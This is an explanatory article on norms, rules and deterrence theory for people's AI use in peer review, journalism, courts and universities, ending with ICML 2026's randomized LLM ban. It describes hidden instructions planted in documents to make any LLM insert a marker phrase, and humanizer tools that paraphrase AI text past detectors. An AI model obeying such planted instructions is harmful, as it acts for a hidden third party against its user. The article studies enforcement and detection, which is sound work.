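# Informal Norms and Formal Rules for Everyday AI Use in Organizations

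## What norms and rules are, and how their effects are measured

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write and edit text on instruction. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have used them in most kinds of work that involve writing, often before their editors, employers or teachers had decided what they thought of it. Some institutions rely on informal means, such as professional custom, codes of ethics, advice to staff and the expectation that colleagues will admit to using a chatbot. Others have issued formal rules with penalties, such as a journal rejecting a paper or a judge fining a lawyer. It is hard to measure whether either approach changes what people do, because most AI use happens in private and leaves no certain trace in the finished text.

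### Norms, guidelines, codes, rules and controls

An informal norm is a shared expectation about how to behave, which people uphold through approval, reputation and conscience rather than official penalties. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) defined the idea precisely in *The Rules We Live By*. A behavioral rule is a norm in a group when enough members know that it applies to a certain type of situation and prefer to follow it as long as they hold two beliefs. The first is that enough others follow it (the empirical expectation). The second is that enough others expect them to follow it, and may be ready to punish them if they don't (the normative expectation). Members who lose either belief no longer prefer to follow the rule. For example, a peer reviewer, an expert who assesses papers for a journal or conference, might avoid chatbots because colleagues do and would think less of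 anyone who didn't. That reason weakens if the reviewer learns that half the colleagues use one.

Bicchieri illustrates the point with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who cares only about these payoffs defects whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. A norm follower ranks mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then cheating a cooperator, and finally being cheated. That player's best move is to do whatever the other does, so the choice depends on what the player expects the other to do.

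Bicchieri's remarks on private behavior such as premarital sex apply fairly well to AI use. When nobody can observe compliance, people who would obey a norm only for fear of disapproval have nothing to fear, and public support for the norm can coexist with frequent private violations. Bicchieri suggests that such norms may last longer than others because nobody sees how many people break them, and may then decay very quickly once this becomes known. If so, publishing a survey of secret AI use could weaken the norm it measures.

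A norm can be written down without becoming a binding rule. The Society of Professional Journalists, a US association, has had a code of ethics for a century and drafted a revision in 2026, with AI as the first reason. *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (Noveck, 2026) describes the code as voluntary and unenforceable. An internal guideline is an organization's written advice on AI use that states no penalty of its own. The news agency AP issued one in 2023, telling its journalists to treat anything a chatbot produces as "unvetted source material". An employer can still discipline staff under its general conduct rules, so this advice may feel like an order.

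An honor code is a written promise of honest work, enforced mainly by the people who make the promise. It is partly a norm, and partly a rule because a breach can lead to formal proceedings. A binding rule is a requirement imposed by someone with authority, with a stated penalty for breach. For example, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned some of its 2026 reviewers from using LLMs. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected papers submitted by reviewers it caught breaking this rule. Conference papers in machine learning count much as journal articles do in other fields.

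A structural control changes the task or setting to make a rule harder to break. Examples are a supervised exam and software that checks whether every citation in a document exists. The term draws on *Talk is cheap* (Corbin, Dawson and Liu, 2025), which distinguishes telling students about AI rules from redesigning the assessment. According to the article, as quoted by Duke Kunshan University, measures that only communicate rules depend on students' "awareness, understanding, and voluntary compliance". A supervised exam depends much less on students' willingness to comply.

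| | Who writes it | Can others see a breach? | Who punishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal norm | Nobody in particular, or a professional body | Seldom, when the act is private | Peers, and one's own conscience |
| Internal guideline | The organization | Sometimes, if an editor or manager checks the work | Nobody, under the guideline itself |
| Honor code | The institution, often with its members | Mainly if fellow members notice | Peers, then a disciplinary body |
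| Binding rule | A court, journal, conference or university | Only as far as the authority looks | The authority that issued it |
| Structural control | Whoever designs the task | Usually, and often on the spot | Often nobody needs to |

Most of the problems with AI come from the middle column. A penalty deters only people who think they might get caught, though others may obey a rule because they consider it legitimate.

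### Use, disclosure, verification and quality

A norm or rule can have four aims. It can restrict whether people use AI, as ICML's stricter policy did for "any stage of reviewing", with an exception for incidental use in tools such as spelling checkers. It can require people to tell an editor, court, teacher, employer or reader that they used AI and for what. *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors* (Reiter and Berinsky, 2026) sets out a disclosure rule for the *American Journal of Political Science* that requires authors to report any use of AI tools, both in the manuscript and in a questionnaire at submission.

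A verification duty requires people to check the content of a text, however they produced it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, includes one in *Use of AI by Authors* because AI output "can be incorrect, incomplete, or biased". A quality rule applies only to the result. Under ICML's rule, reviewers could face discipline for any hallucinated content (facts or references a model had made up), whichever AI policy they were under.

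Authors miss errors despite careful checking, or produce accurate work without checking it, more often than one might expect. Because only the errors surface later, institutions tend to infer from an error that the author didn't check, and they overlook authors who skipped the check but made no errors.

Many policies regulate several things at once. The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, prohibits certain uses of AI, requires authors to disclose others and holds them responsible for accuracy, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026). Rules also differ between institutions in the same field. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) compares two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. ICLR requires authors to disclose that they used a model to tidy their English, while NeurIPS does not.

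The same act can occur in different settings. For example, someone might write a draft, paste it into a chatbot, ask for clearer prose and paste the answer back.

ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* treats AI spell-checking and grammar correction in medical papers as generally acceptable, while the acceptability of using AI to generate content depends on context. The author should still describe any such use in the cover letter and, where appropriate, in the paper. Journals may treat failure to disclose it as misconduct in some circumstances.

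Many courts have no specific rule about using a chatbot to polish a legal brief. By signing a filing in a US federal court, a lawyer already certifies that a reasonable inquiry supports its legal claims, including any the chatbot added. Some judges also issue certification orders, which require filers to state whether they used AI or that they checked its output. Under such an order, omitting the statement is itself a violation. If the draft contains a client's confidential information, pasting it into the chatbot may also be a violation.

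AP's rules on how reporters may use AI changed between 2023 and 2026. The 2023 guidance let staff experiment with ChatGPT but not use it to create publishable content, which arguably ruled out pasting its answers into a story. By July 2026, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), the agency allowed AI help with grammar, headlines and summaries if a journalist reviewed the output.

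Stanford Teaching Commons' *Academic Honesty and Stanford's Honor Code* describes guidance that treats a student's use of a chatbot like help from another person. Students may not have it substantially complete an assignment, but having it polish a finished draft seems closer to asking a roommate to proofread. Each instructor can set a stricter or looser policy, so the same use may be allowed in one course and prohibited in another.

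A policy can succeed on one target and fail on another. Suppose the chatbot also inserted a reference that does not exist while it was tidying the prose. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja et al., 2026) found that LLMs told only to polish a text occasionally add new content. An author could follow the disclosure rule but fail to catch the false reference, or could catch it and deliver a sound paper but break the rule by hiding the editing.

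### What "changed behavior" can mean

People may respond to a rule by using AI less, disclosing it more, making fewer errors, or hiding their use better. In the data, hiding can look the same as obeying the rule. Saha and colleagues ran wholly AI-written peer reviews through a "humanizer", a commercial tool that paraphrases AI text to escape detection. Pangram, a leading commercial AI detector, labeled all of the reviews "AI" before the treatment. Afterwards it labeled 44.6% "AI" and 48.2% "Mixed". If every reviewer who broke a conference's AI rule used such a tool, a chair who counted only the "AI" labels would record a fall of more than half, even though reviewers had not changed how they wrote.

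The share of AI users who declare their use is a better measure of disclosure than the number of declarations, which can rise simply because more people use AI. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that acknowledged AI writing help in the methods or acknowledgments. That is far below any estimate of use, but the count misses some disclosures because some journals collect declarations in a cover letter or submission form that readers never see.

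Readers, clients and patients mostly care about errors, but someone has to check the text to find them. People also made errors before chatbots existed, so a count of bad citations means little without a baseline from earlier years.

### Asking people, catching them, and planting markers

Only self-report can measure uses that leave no trace in the text, such as asking a chatbot to explain a paper before reviewing it. But people underreport what they are not supposed to do, and those who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. In an anonymous survey after ICML 2026, 22.5% of responding reviewers who were barred from using LLMs admitted using one. The survey drew 1,486 valid responses from a committee of nearly 20,000, and the organizers had excluded anyone already caught breaking the ban. Underreporting and this exclusion both lower the figure, while differences between those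 who answered and those who didn't could bias it in either direction.

Counts of people caught breaking a rule are usually built from solid cases, but the total depends on how hard anyone looks as well as on how many people offend. If court sanctions over AI double in a year, lawyers may have grown more careless, or opposing counsel may have started to check every citation. The count also leaves out lawyers whose chatbots invented nothing.

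Hidden markers are a more systematic way to catch people who break a ban on AI use. The organizer adds an instruction to a document, hidden from human readers, for any LLM to include a particular odd phrase in its answer. If the phrase appears in someone's submitted work, that person almost certainly gave the document to a model. False accusations are very rare, but the method misses anyone who rewrites the output, spots the instruction, or pastes in only their own notes. ICML used such a check and flagged about 1.5% of reviews covered by the ban, far below the share of reviewers who admitted breaking it.

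### Estimating AI text in a whole population

Another approach gives up on individuals. LLMs favor certain words, so a large batch of texts with some AI writing in it has slightly shifted word frequencies. The analyst takes one set of texts that people wrote before chatbots and another that a model generated, and records how often each word appears in each. If *a* is the unknown share of AI text in a new batch, the expected frequency of a word *w* is

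P(*w*) = (1 − *a*) × P_human(*w*) + *a* × P_AI(*w*).

In an invented example, a word appears in 1% of human abstracts, 11% of AI abstracts and 3% of this year's abstracts, so *a* is 20%. Real studies combine many words and choose the value of *a* that makes the whole batch most probable. This is called maximum likelihood estimation. He and Bu applied it to more than 5.2 million papers. They cross-checked it with the "excess word" method, which identifies words that have become more common than earlier years would predict.

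Averaging over thousands of texts makes these estimates fairly stable, so they suit comparisons between journals with and without an AI policy, but they are of no use in a misconduct case. He and Bu say that their method gives group-level probabilities and cannot tell permitted polishing from forbidden drafting. They also say that formulaic technical prose or the habits of non-native English writers may produce false signals. Over time, the estimates can drift even if actual use does not change. They can fall if writers learn which words look suspicious and delete them, or rise if people read a model's output and pick up the words it uses often.

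### AI detectors and the problem of polished text

An AI detector estimates whether a text was written by AI. Some detectors need no special training. They run the text through a language model and compute how predictable each word is, given the words before it. A standard summary is perplexity, the exponential of the average −log *p* per word, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word. AI text tends to have low perplexity, so the operator picks a cutoff and flags text that falls below it. Commercial products such as Pangram and GPTZero are classifiers trained on very large collections of human text paired with AI imitations.

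Saha and colleagues ran an unusually thorough test of five detectors. They started with 3,499 peer reviews from 2017 or earlier, before chatbots could have helped write them, and had several LLMs produce more reviews with varying amounts of human input. The models wrote some reviews from the paper alone, expanded a human reviewer's key points in others, and in the rest only polished a complete human review for grammar and flow. With the humanized texts, the collection contained 50,156 reviews.

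The commercial detectors did well on reviews that were entirely AI-generated or entirely human-written. Pangram identified 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews and flagged none of the human ones, while GPTZero identified 95.8% and flagged 1%. The human reviews are old and public, so they may have been in the detectors' training data, which could have lowered the false-positive rates. The best free detector caught only about 70% of the fully AI-generated reviews once the test included newer models and more varied prompts.

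The detectors made errors on reviews that an LLM had polished. Many conferences allow reviewers to use LLMs only for polishing, so these reviews follow the rule. Pangram still labeled 3.1% of them fully "AI", and GPTZero 3.4%. The rate also depended on which model did the polishing. Pangram's ranged from 0.5% with GPT-5 to 5.5% with a version of Qwen, an open model from China. Under a total ban, the same reviews are violations, and the error is to label them human. Pangram did so for 74.7% of them and GPTZero for 10.5%. A detector's error rate therefore depends on the rule it is used to enforce.

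Weak software is only part of the difficulty. Polishing changes the word choice and sentence rhythm that detectors rely on, but leaves the reviewer's judgments in place. The text alone may not show whether a person made those judgments, because texts produced in different ways can read alike. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia add that a reviewer who writes a full assessment and has a model correct the English satisfies most rules but looks suspicious to a detector, while one who pastes a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot and then writes every word by hand breaks the rules without looking suspicious.

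These percentages apply to short texts. A review of about 350 words usually fits in a single Pangram window, the stretch of text that the software scores at one time, whereas a full paper spans many. If errors in different windows were independent, a merely polished paper would almost never have most of its windows flagged. But an author's style runs through the whole paper and may cause the same error in many windows. Saha and colleagues warn against extrapolating from the 3% to whole papers in either direction.

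### How many of the accused are innocent

Even an accurate detector can accuse more innocent people than guilty ones if few people break the rule. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia give the example of a venue with 20,000 submissions and a detector that catches 80% of violators.

| Share of authors in violation | Compliant authors wrongly flagged | Violators flagged | Compliant authors flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
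|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 800 of 1,000 | 190 of 19,000 | 19% |
| 1% | 1% | 160 of 200 | 198 of 19,800 | 55% |
| 1% | 5% | 160 of 200 | 990 of 19,800 | 86% |

The top two rows use the same detector and differ only in the base rate, the share of people who actually break the rule. This difference changes the share of flagged people who are innocent. In general, if *v* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the innocent share of those flagged is *f*(1 − *v*) / [*f*(1 − *v*) + *dv*].

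Pangram's measured rates can replace the hypothetical ones. Suppose a conference allows AI polishing and receives 20,000 reviews. If 1% are wholly AI-written and half of the rest are written by people and polished with AI, Pangram would catch about 197 of the 200 wholly AI-written reviews and wrongly flag about 307 of the 9,900 polished ones. The false accusations would all fall on people who used AI as the rule allowed, so Pangram's clean record on purely human text would not prevent them.

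The argument assumes that violations are rare, which may not be true of AI use. At ICML, more than a fifth of the responding reviewers under the ban admitted to breaking it, although many such uses would not produce a wholly AI-written review. If the share of offenders in the last example rises from 1% to 20%, the detector flags about 3,932 guilty reviews and 248 innocent ones, so roughly one accusation in seventeen is false. That error rate might be tolerable for a population estimate. If the flags were used for punishment, however, reviewers would have to answer false charges over 248 reviews, and a bare score of 0.87, as Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia point out, gives them nothing to rebut.

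## What theories of compliance predict

A ban on AI deters people only if they expect to get caught, and detectors miss some violators and accuse some innocent people. Economists, psychologists and legal scholars studied this kind of problem long before chatbots, and they disagree about why people obey rules. Some focus on the odds of punishment, while others focus on whether people respect the authority, what they infer from a rule about their peers, or what those peers will tolerate.

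### The arithmetic of getting caught

The simplest theory treats breaking a rule as a choice like any other. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker assumed that a person commits an offense if it brings more expected utility than other uses of the same time and resources. He meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as felonies. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

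Let *g* be the gain from breaking a rule, *p* the chance of detection and punishment, and *F* the penalty. A violator keeps the gain either way and pays the penalty with probability *p*, so the average result is *g* − *pF*. Someone who complies gets zero. A person who cares only about the average therefore complies when

*pF* > *g*.

Suppose a chatbot would save a reviewer 5 hours, but if the reviewer were caught, the conference would reject a paper they had spent weeks on, a loss equivalent to 200 hours. If the chance of getting caught is 2%, the expected penalty is 4 hours, so the reviewer uses the chatbot. At 5%, the expected penalty is 10 hours, so the reviewer doesn't. The break-even point is 5/200, or 2.5%.

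False accusations weaken the incentive to comply. If compliant reviewers are punished with probability *q*, they lose *qF* on average, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*F* > *g*. If a detector catches 5% of violators but also flags 3% of innocent reviewers, breaking the rule raises the chance of punishment by only 2 percentage points. This adds 4 hours to the expected penalty, which is no longer enough to deter violations.

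The ICML results give a rough estimate of *p* in practice. Hidden markers flagged about 1.5% of reviews, and 22.5% of surveyed reviewers admitted breaking the ban, so if both rates held for the whole committee, the conference caught about one violator in fifteen. With a 200-hour penalty, the expected loss from breaking the ban was about 13 hours, probably more than a chatbot saves on a review. Many reviewers still took the risk, perhaps because they didn't know about the markers. People respond to the risk they perceive, so secret checks do little to deter them.

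By this calculation, an institution can make up for a lower chance of punishment by making the punishment harsher. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 hours deters exactly as well as a 5% chance of losing 200, and harsh penalties usually take fewer resources than thorough checks. Becker noted that people with experience of the courts believed the chance of punishment mattered more than its size, and that no prominent theory explained why.

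The criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of being caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment. In Florida, offending barely falls when people turn 18, though adult courts punish them much more harshly. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. California's threat of 25 years or more in prison for a third serious felony did lower arrest rates by about 20% among those at risk, but the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crime it prevented. By contrast, studies of policing consistently find that more officers on the street reduce serious crime.

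Nagin's explanation applies readily to professional life. Much of the penalty for getting caught is informal, such as censure by friends and family or a loss of standing, and an arrest alone can trigger it. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, *F* is the fine and *R* is the informal penalty, the expected penalty is *p*(*F* + *R*). Suppose a sanctioned lawyer's fine is equivalent to 50 hours of work and the embarrassment to 150. Doubling the fine raises the total from 200 to 250, so the expected penalty rises by 25%, whereas doubling the chance of getting caught doubles the expected penalty.

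The penalty must still be severe enough to matter. In an experiment on unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short jail term gave people a powerful incentive to pay. The speed of punishment may matter too. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks it behind likelihood and ahead of severity, although Nagin considers its effect ambiguous even in theory.

Most of this evidence concerns crimes that a passing police officer could see. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud changed much less. Secret AI use is more like fraud. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly as sentinels, whose presence prevents offenses, and less by making arrests afterwards. A proctor at a supervised exam is a sentinel, while running a detector on a finished essay is more like investigating after the offense. If deterrence theory is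 right, noncompliance should fall when institutions start checking and make this known, but change little when they only raise the penalty.

### A fine that increased lateness

A penalty can also increase the behavior it is meant to reduce. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, ran an experiment in ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay when parents came late, but the contract stated no penalty for lateness. For four weeks the researchers only counted late pickups. Six randomly selected centers then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of ten minutes or more, while the other four served as controls. After twelve weeks the six centers dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

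| Late pickups per center per week | Before (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

With about 34 children per center, late pickups went from roughly one in twenty to one in ten.

Becker's condition, as it stands, can't explain why lateness rose after the fine was introduced. The teachers noticed every late parent, so a fine should have reduced lateness or, if it was too small, had no effect. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two interpretations and say they can't tell from their data which is right. Perhaps parents had always weighed the likely penalty, but didn't know what the center would do about repeated lateness and may have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. They then took the fine to mean that 10 shekels was the worst that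 could happen, so they expected a smaller penalty than before. Or perhaps parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse. Once it had a price, they bought as much as they liked, and they kept coming late after the fine was removed.

If a court announced a $500 fine for invented citations and lawyers became less careful, the remedy would depend on why they had been careful before. If they had feared suspension, the fine would have reassured them, and the court could correct this by adding that suspension remained possible. That addition would not restore their sense of shame if they had been careful out of shame instead.

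Nick Brown, quoted in *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (Gelman, 2024), found it hard to believe that the study took place exactly as described, partly because the number of children in each center seems never to change over 20 weeks. A commenter replied that the paper may just give the number enrolled. Brown also says that the economist Ariel Rubinstein had similar concerns and asked to speak to the centers' staff, but that the authors had lost the list of names.

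Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment in ten centers whose managers had agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness again rose under the fine, and it rose further after the fine was removed. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before. This is slightly at odds with the idea that the fine relieved guilt, since one might then expect the most scrupulous parents to change most. The study is a short draft and lacks the promised full analysis.

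Laboratory work suggests that people react to fines in opposite ways, which the average effect can hide. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance for a task and let them abandon it, which left a partner with extra work. A fine payable to the partner did not change average performance, but it made pro-social participants less likely to do the work and self-interested ones more likely. When the money went to the experimenter instead, so that it no longer looked like compensation, the fine improved compliance among the pro-social participants. *Fee vs Fine* reports similarly mixed reactions, but there a "fee" worked better than a "fine", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fines backfire because they put a price on misconduct.

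So a small penalty for misusing AI could do harm in a newsroom full of conscientious reporters and some good in one where nobody cared. Average results from one organization would therefore be of little use in predicting the penalty's effect in another.

### Legitimacy and the message in a rule

The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people obey rules mostly because they think the authority has a right to make them. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Those who saw the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking fewer everyday laws, even after he controlled for how likely they thought punishment was. Whether they saw these authorities as legitimate depended heavily on whether officials had treated them fairly and listened to their side. The evidence is self-reported, and breaking laws may lower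 people's opinion of the police, though the second interviews help with that problem.

If Tyler is right, compliance with AI rules should be higher where people think the rules and procedures are fair, even among institutions whose enforcement is equally weak. Punishing a student based only on an AI detector's score could then make other students, who were never accused, less willing to cooperate with the university.

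Legal scholars add that a rule can change behavior through what it expresses. Cass Sunstein's *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996) argues that a law can shift norms by publicly stating how people should behave. Laws that require owners to clean up after their dogs are a standard example, since many people seem to follow them with hardly any enforcement. Richard McAdams's *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015) describes how a law could influence people who don't fear punishment. The law can help them coordinate, as a yield sign does for drivers, and its passage can give them evidence that many others disapprove of the conduct.

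On this theory, a new AI policy should change behavior soon after publication, even if nobody checks compliance, and mostly among people who were unsure what their colleagues expected. Disclosure should rise more at a journal that adopts a disclosure rule than at similar journals that don't. But a rule can also convey the wrong information. Employees who read a stern memo about secret chatbot use learn that many of their colleagues are doing it, which could weaken the norm just as a published survey might.

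### Groups that govern themselves

Robert Ellickson, a law professor, thinks formal rules matter much less among people who deal with each other all the time. His book *Order without Law* (1991) describes how ranchers and their neighbors in Shasta County, California, handled stray cattle through their own norms. Good neighbors almost never went to court, even under severe provocation, according to Reason's *The Irrelevance of Law*. Ellickson also discusses professors, who happily photocopied each other's articles regardless of copyright law.

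Ellickson (1989), in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, predicts that close-knit groups will develop norms that maximize their members' total wealth in everyday matters. A group is close-knit when its members have continuing relationships that give each of them enough power and information to control the others informally. His evidence comes from disputes between whaling ships. Off Greenland, where British crews hunted slow right whales, a whale belonged to whoever had it on a line. American crews often hunted sperm whales, which fought harder and broke lines, so they tended to give the whale to the ship whose harpoon struck first, as long as that ship kept up the chase. Both norms rewarded the hardest part of the hunt and let others take whales that the first ship had lost.

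Whaling captains met at sea and in a few small ports, where gossip about misconduct could hurt them. For more than a century, American whalers apparently settled disputes over whales without help from American courts. The first lawsuits concerned whales caught in the 1850s, when the industry was starting to decline. Ellickson suggests that whalers who expected the trade to end had less reason to cooperate, though he admits that explanations after the fact can be too neat. Norms that enrich a group can also harm outsiders by more than the group gains, and he acknowledges that the whalers' norms did nothing to stop them from depleting the oceans.

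Ellickson's theory predicts that informal norms for AI use will work in a small newsroom or laboratory and fail in a pool of 20,000 anonymous reviewers. Even where norms work, they may not be strict. Colleagues who all save time with chatbots may tolerate each other's silence about it, much as the professors tolerated photocopying, even if this harms readers or clients. Even close colleagues may lack the information that the theory requires, because they can't see who pasted what into a chatbot.

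### Whether to admit using AI

Someone who has already used AI, under a rule that permits it but requires disclosure, has to decide whether to own up. Let *c* be the cost to the person's reputation of admitting it, *F* the penalty for hiding it, *p* the chance of discovery and *h* the value the person puts on honesty. The user discloses when

*c* < *pF* + *h*.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that readers think less of a manuscript once they know AI helped with it.

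The person could also avoid AI, which limits what a disclosure rule can achieve. With the same 5-hour gain and 200-hour penalty, and honesty valued at half an hour, avoiding AI yields 0, using it openly yields 5 − *c*, and using it secretly yields 5 − 200*p* − 0.5.

| Chance of discovery | Result of hiding, in hours | If admitting AI use costs 3 hours | If admitting AI use costs 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
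| 0.5% | 3.5 | Hides it | Hides it |
| 2% | 0.5 | Discloses | Hides it |
| 5% | −5.5 | Discloses | Avoids AI |

A 2% chance of discovery was too low to enforce a ban, but it is enough to produce disclosure if the burden of admitting AI use is only 3 hours. If the burden is 8 hours, more than the AI saves, no amount of enforcement produces disclosure. People hide their use when the risk is low and give up AI when it is high, so the disclosure rule turns into a ban. An institution that wants honest declarations has to keep the burden of making them low, for instance by telling examiners or referees not to mark down work that includes one. Under an actual ban, declaring AI use means admitting a violation, so *c* includes the full penalty.

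Economists have an argument, known as unraveling, that people will disclose information without being required to. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed it in separate papers in 1981, for sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it. Suppose three sellers have goods worth 90, 60 and 30. If none of them discloses quality, buyers pay the average, 60. The seller of the best goods gains by proving their quality. Buyers then expect an average of 45 from the other two, so the middle seller also proves quality, and buyers can infer that the last seller's goods are worth 30. By the same logic, authors who wrote every word themselves would say so, light users of AI would follow, and readers could conclude that those who said nothing had relied on it heavily.

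Unraveling works only if others can check the claims. An author generally can't prove that no chatbot was involved, and a heavy user can make the same claim just as easily. Readers therefore learn little from the claim or its absence, and have to treat everyone as average. Castellacci and colleagues point out that a peer reviewer who didn't use AI has no way to demonstrate it. Disclosure rules also reverse the order that unraveling depends on, because the people with the least flattering news are supposed to speak first. Unraveling might work if people wrote under supervision. A saved history of drafts would help less, because someone can retype a chatbot's text.

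Castellacci and colleagues conclude that nondisclosure is a commons problem, like overgrazing on a shared pasture, rather than an ethical failure. An author who discloses takes the reputational risk alone, while everyone shares the benefits, such as sounder peer review and greater public trust. For example, if each disclosure in a field of 1,000 researchers took its author 3 hours and saved every researcher 36 seconds, it would save 10 hours in total. The field would gain if everybody disclosed, but each author would do better by not disclosing. Castellacci and colleagues think this is why urging researchers to disclose has failed, and the very low disclosure rates in journals are consistent with their explanation.

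They overstate the contrast with ethics, since people who valued honesty enough would disclose anyway. They propose disclosure that is "mandatory, standardized, and verifiable". A journal can easily require a standard form, but nobody has worked out how to verify what people disclose, and without verification a mandate raises *F* but leaves *p* unchanged.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations, some for centuries, without ruining them. In these long-lasting commons, the monitors were usually users or answered to the users, and sanctions were graduated, mild for a first offense and heavier for repeated or serious ones. In the Swiss village of Törbel, residents could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed over the winter, and the official who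 fined violators kept half the money.

Ostrom's findings suggest that people will comply with AI rules more when colleagues check each other's work and a first breach brings a mild penalty than when a distant authority relies on a severe one. Monitoring would be the weak point, because colleagues can't count each other's prompts the way villagers can count a neighbor's cows. Her support for mild sanctions also seems to conflict with the day-care experiment, where a small fine backfired. This may be because people in a graduated system expect a heavier penalty if they break the rule again, whereas the day-care fine stayed at 10 shekels however often a parent was late.

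## A randomized ban on AI in peer review

For its 2026 conference, ICML banned some reviewers from using LLMs at all and let others use them for a few purposes. A lottery decided which policy applied to about 1,900 of the reviewers. Two large groups formed by lottery should otherwise behave alike on average, so the policy probably caused any sizable difference between them. Other publishers, including a group of cancer journals, have also banned AI in reviewing, but a ban that covers everyone at once leaves no comparison group.

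At ICML, four reviewers usually read each paper, report on it and score it from 1 to 6. An area chair, who oversees the reviews of a batch of papers, weighs the reports and recommends whether to accept the paper. Kim and colleagues report that submissions grew from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, when the conference needed 17,886 reviewers. To find that many, ICML relies on reciprocal reviewing, in which submitters must nominate one author of each paper as a reviewer. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, reviewers who neglect the job can lose every paper on which they are an author, and breaking the AI policy counts as neglect. Because reviewers have their own papers at stake, ICML has much more power over them than a journal editor usually has over volunteers.

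### Two policies and two lotteries

ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), who organized the next conference, explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* why they changed the policy. In a survey of past reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred to review under a ban, and about 30% strongly preferred a policy that allowed some AI help. Only 74 people answered, but the organizers concluded that either policy alone would alienate a large part of the field, so they offered both.

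The conservative policy banned LLM use completely. Under the permissive policy, reviewers could give a submission to an LLM that met certain privacy conditions, ask it to explain concepts or find related work, and have it polish their finished review. ICML explicitly barred them from asking it to summarize the paper, judge its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or write the review. Both policies were binding and carried the same penalty. On the review form, every reviewer had to affirm that they had "strictly followed" their assigned policy and understood that they could lose their own submissions if they hadn't.

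Authors insisted on the ban for 29% of papers in the main track. Among reviewers, 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred the permissive policy and 50% would accept either. The organizers randomly assigned only reviewers who would accept either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one, putting 1,008 under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy. The policy for the other 15,000 or so reviewers depended on their own preferences and those of authors.

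*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy was assigned to the ban. The experiment therefore didn't test the ban on the people who would probably have found it hardest to obey. A conference that banned AI for everyone could expect more noncompliance than ICML had.

In a second lottery, the organizers took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy and moved a random 10% (1,686) to the ban. Every reviewer of a moved paper was under the ban, while the other papers could have reviewers under either policy.

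### What the ban changed

Kim and colleagues ran 500 reviews from each group of randomized reviewers through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It classed 48.2% of reviews written under the ban as human-written (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 52.6%), against 35.4% of those written under the permissive policy (31.2% to 39.6%). The difference is 12.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points if the reviews were independent of one another. The ban therefore reduced the share of reviews with detectable AI text from about 65% to 52%, or by a fifth.

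The ban's true effect on AI use could be larger or smaller than measured. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram usually labels a human review polished by an LLM as human, so if the ban mainly stopped reviewers from polishing with LLMs, much of its effect would go undetected. But reviewers under the ban had more reason to disguise AI text, which would make the effect look larger than it was.

For authors, the ban made a bigger difference. Pangram classed 58.8% of reviews as human-written for papers that the lottery had moved to the ban, compared with 37.0% for papers that stayed under the permissive policy. But moving a paper to the ban also gave it more reviewers who had asked for a ban, and they used less AI than people who would accept either policy. Part of the gap may therefore come from who did the reviewing rather than from the rule itself.

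Scores and decisions hardly changed. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers moved to the ban and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, respectively. For 940 papers, Kim and colleagues could compare randomized reviewers from both groups who had reviewed the same paper. Their scores differed by 0.002 points on average (confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071), and they were equally confident in their judgments.

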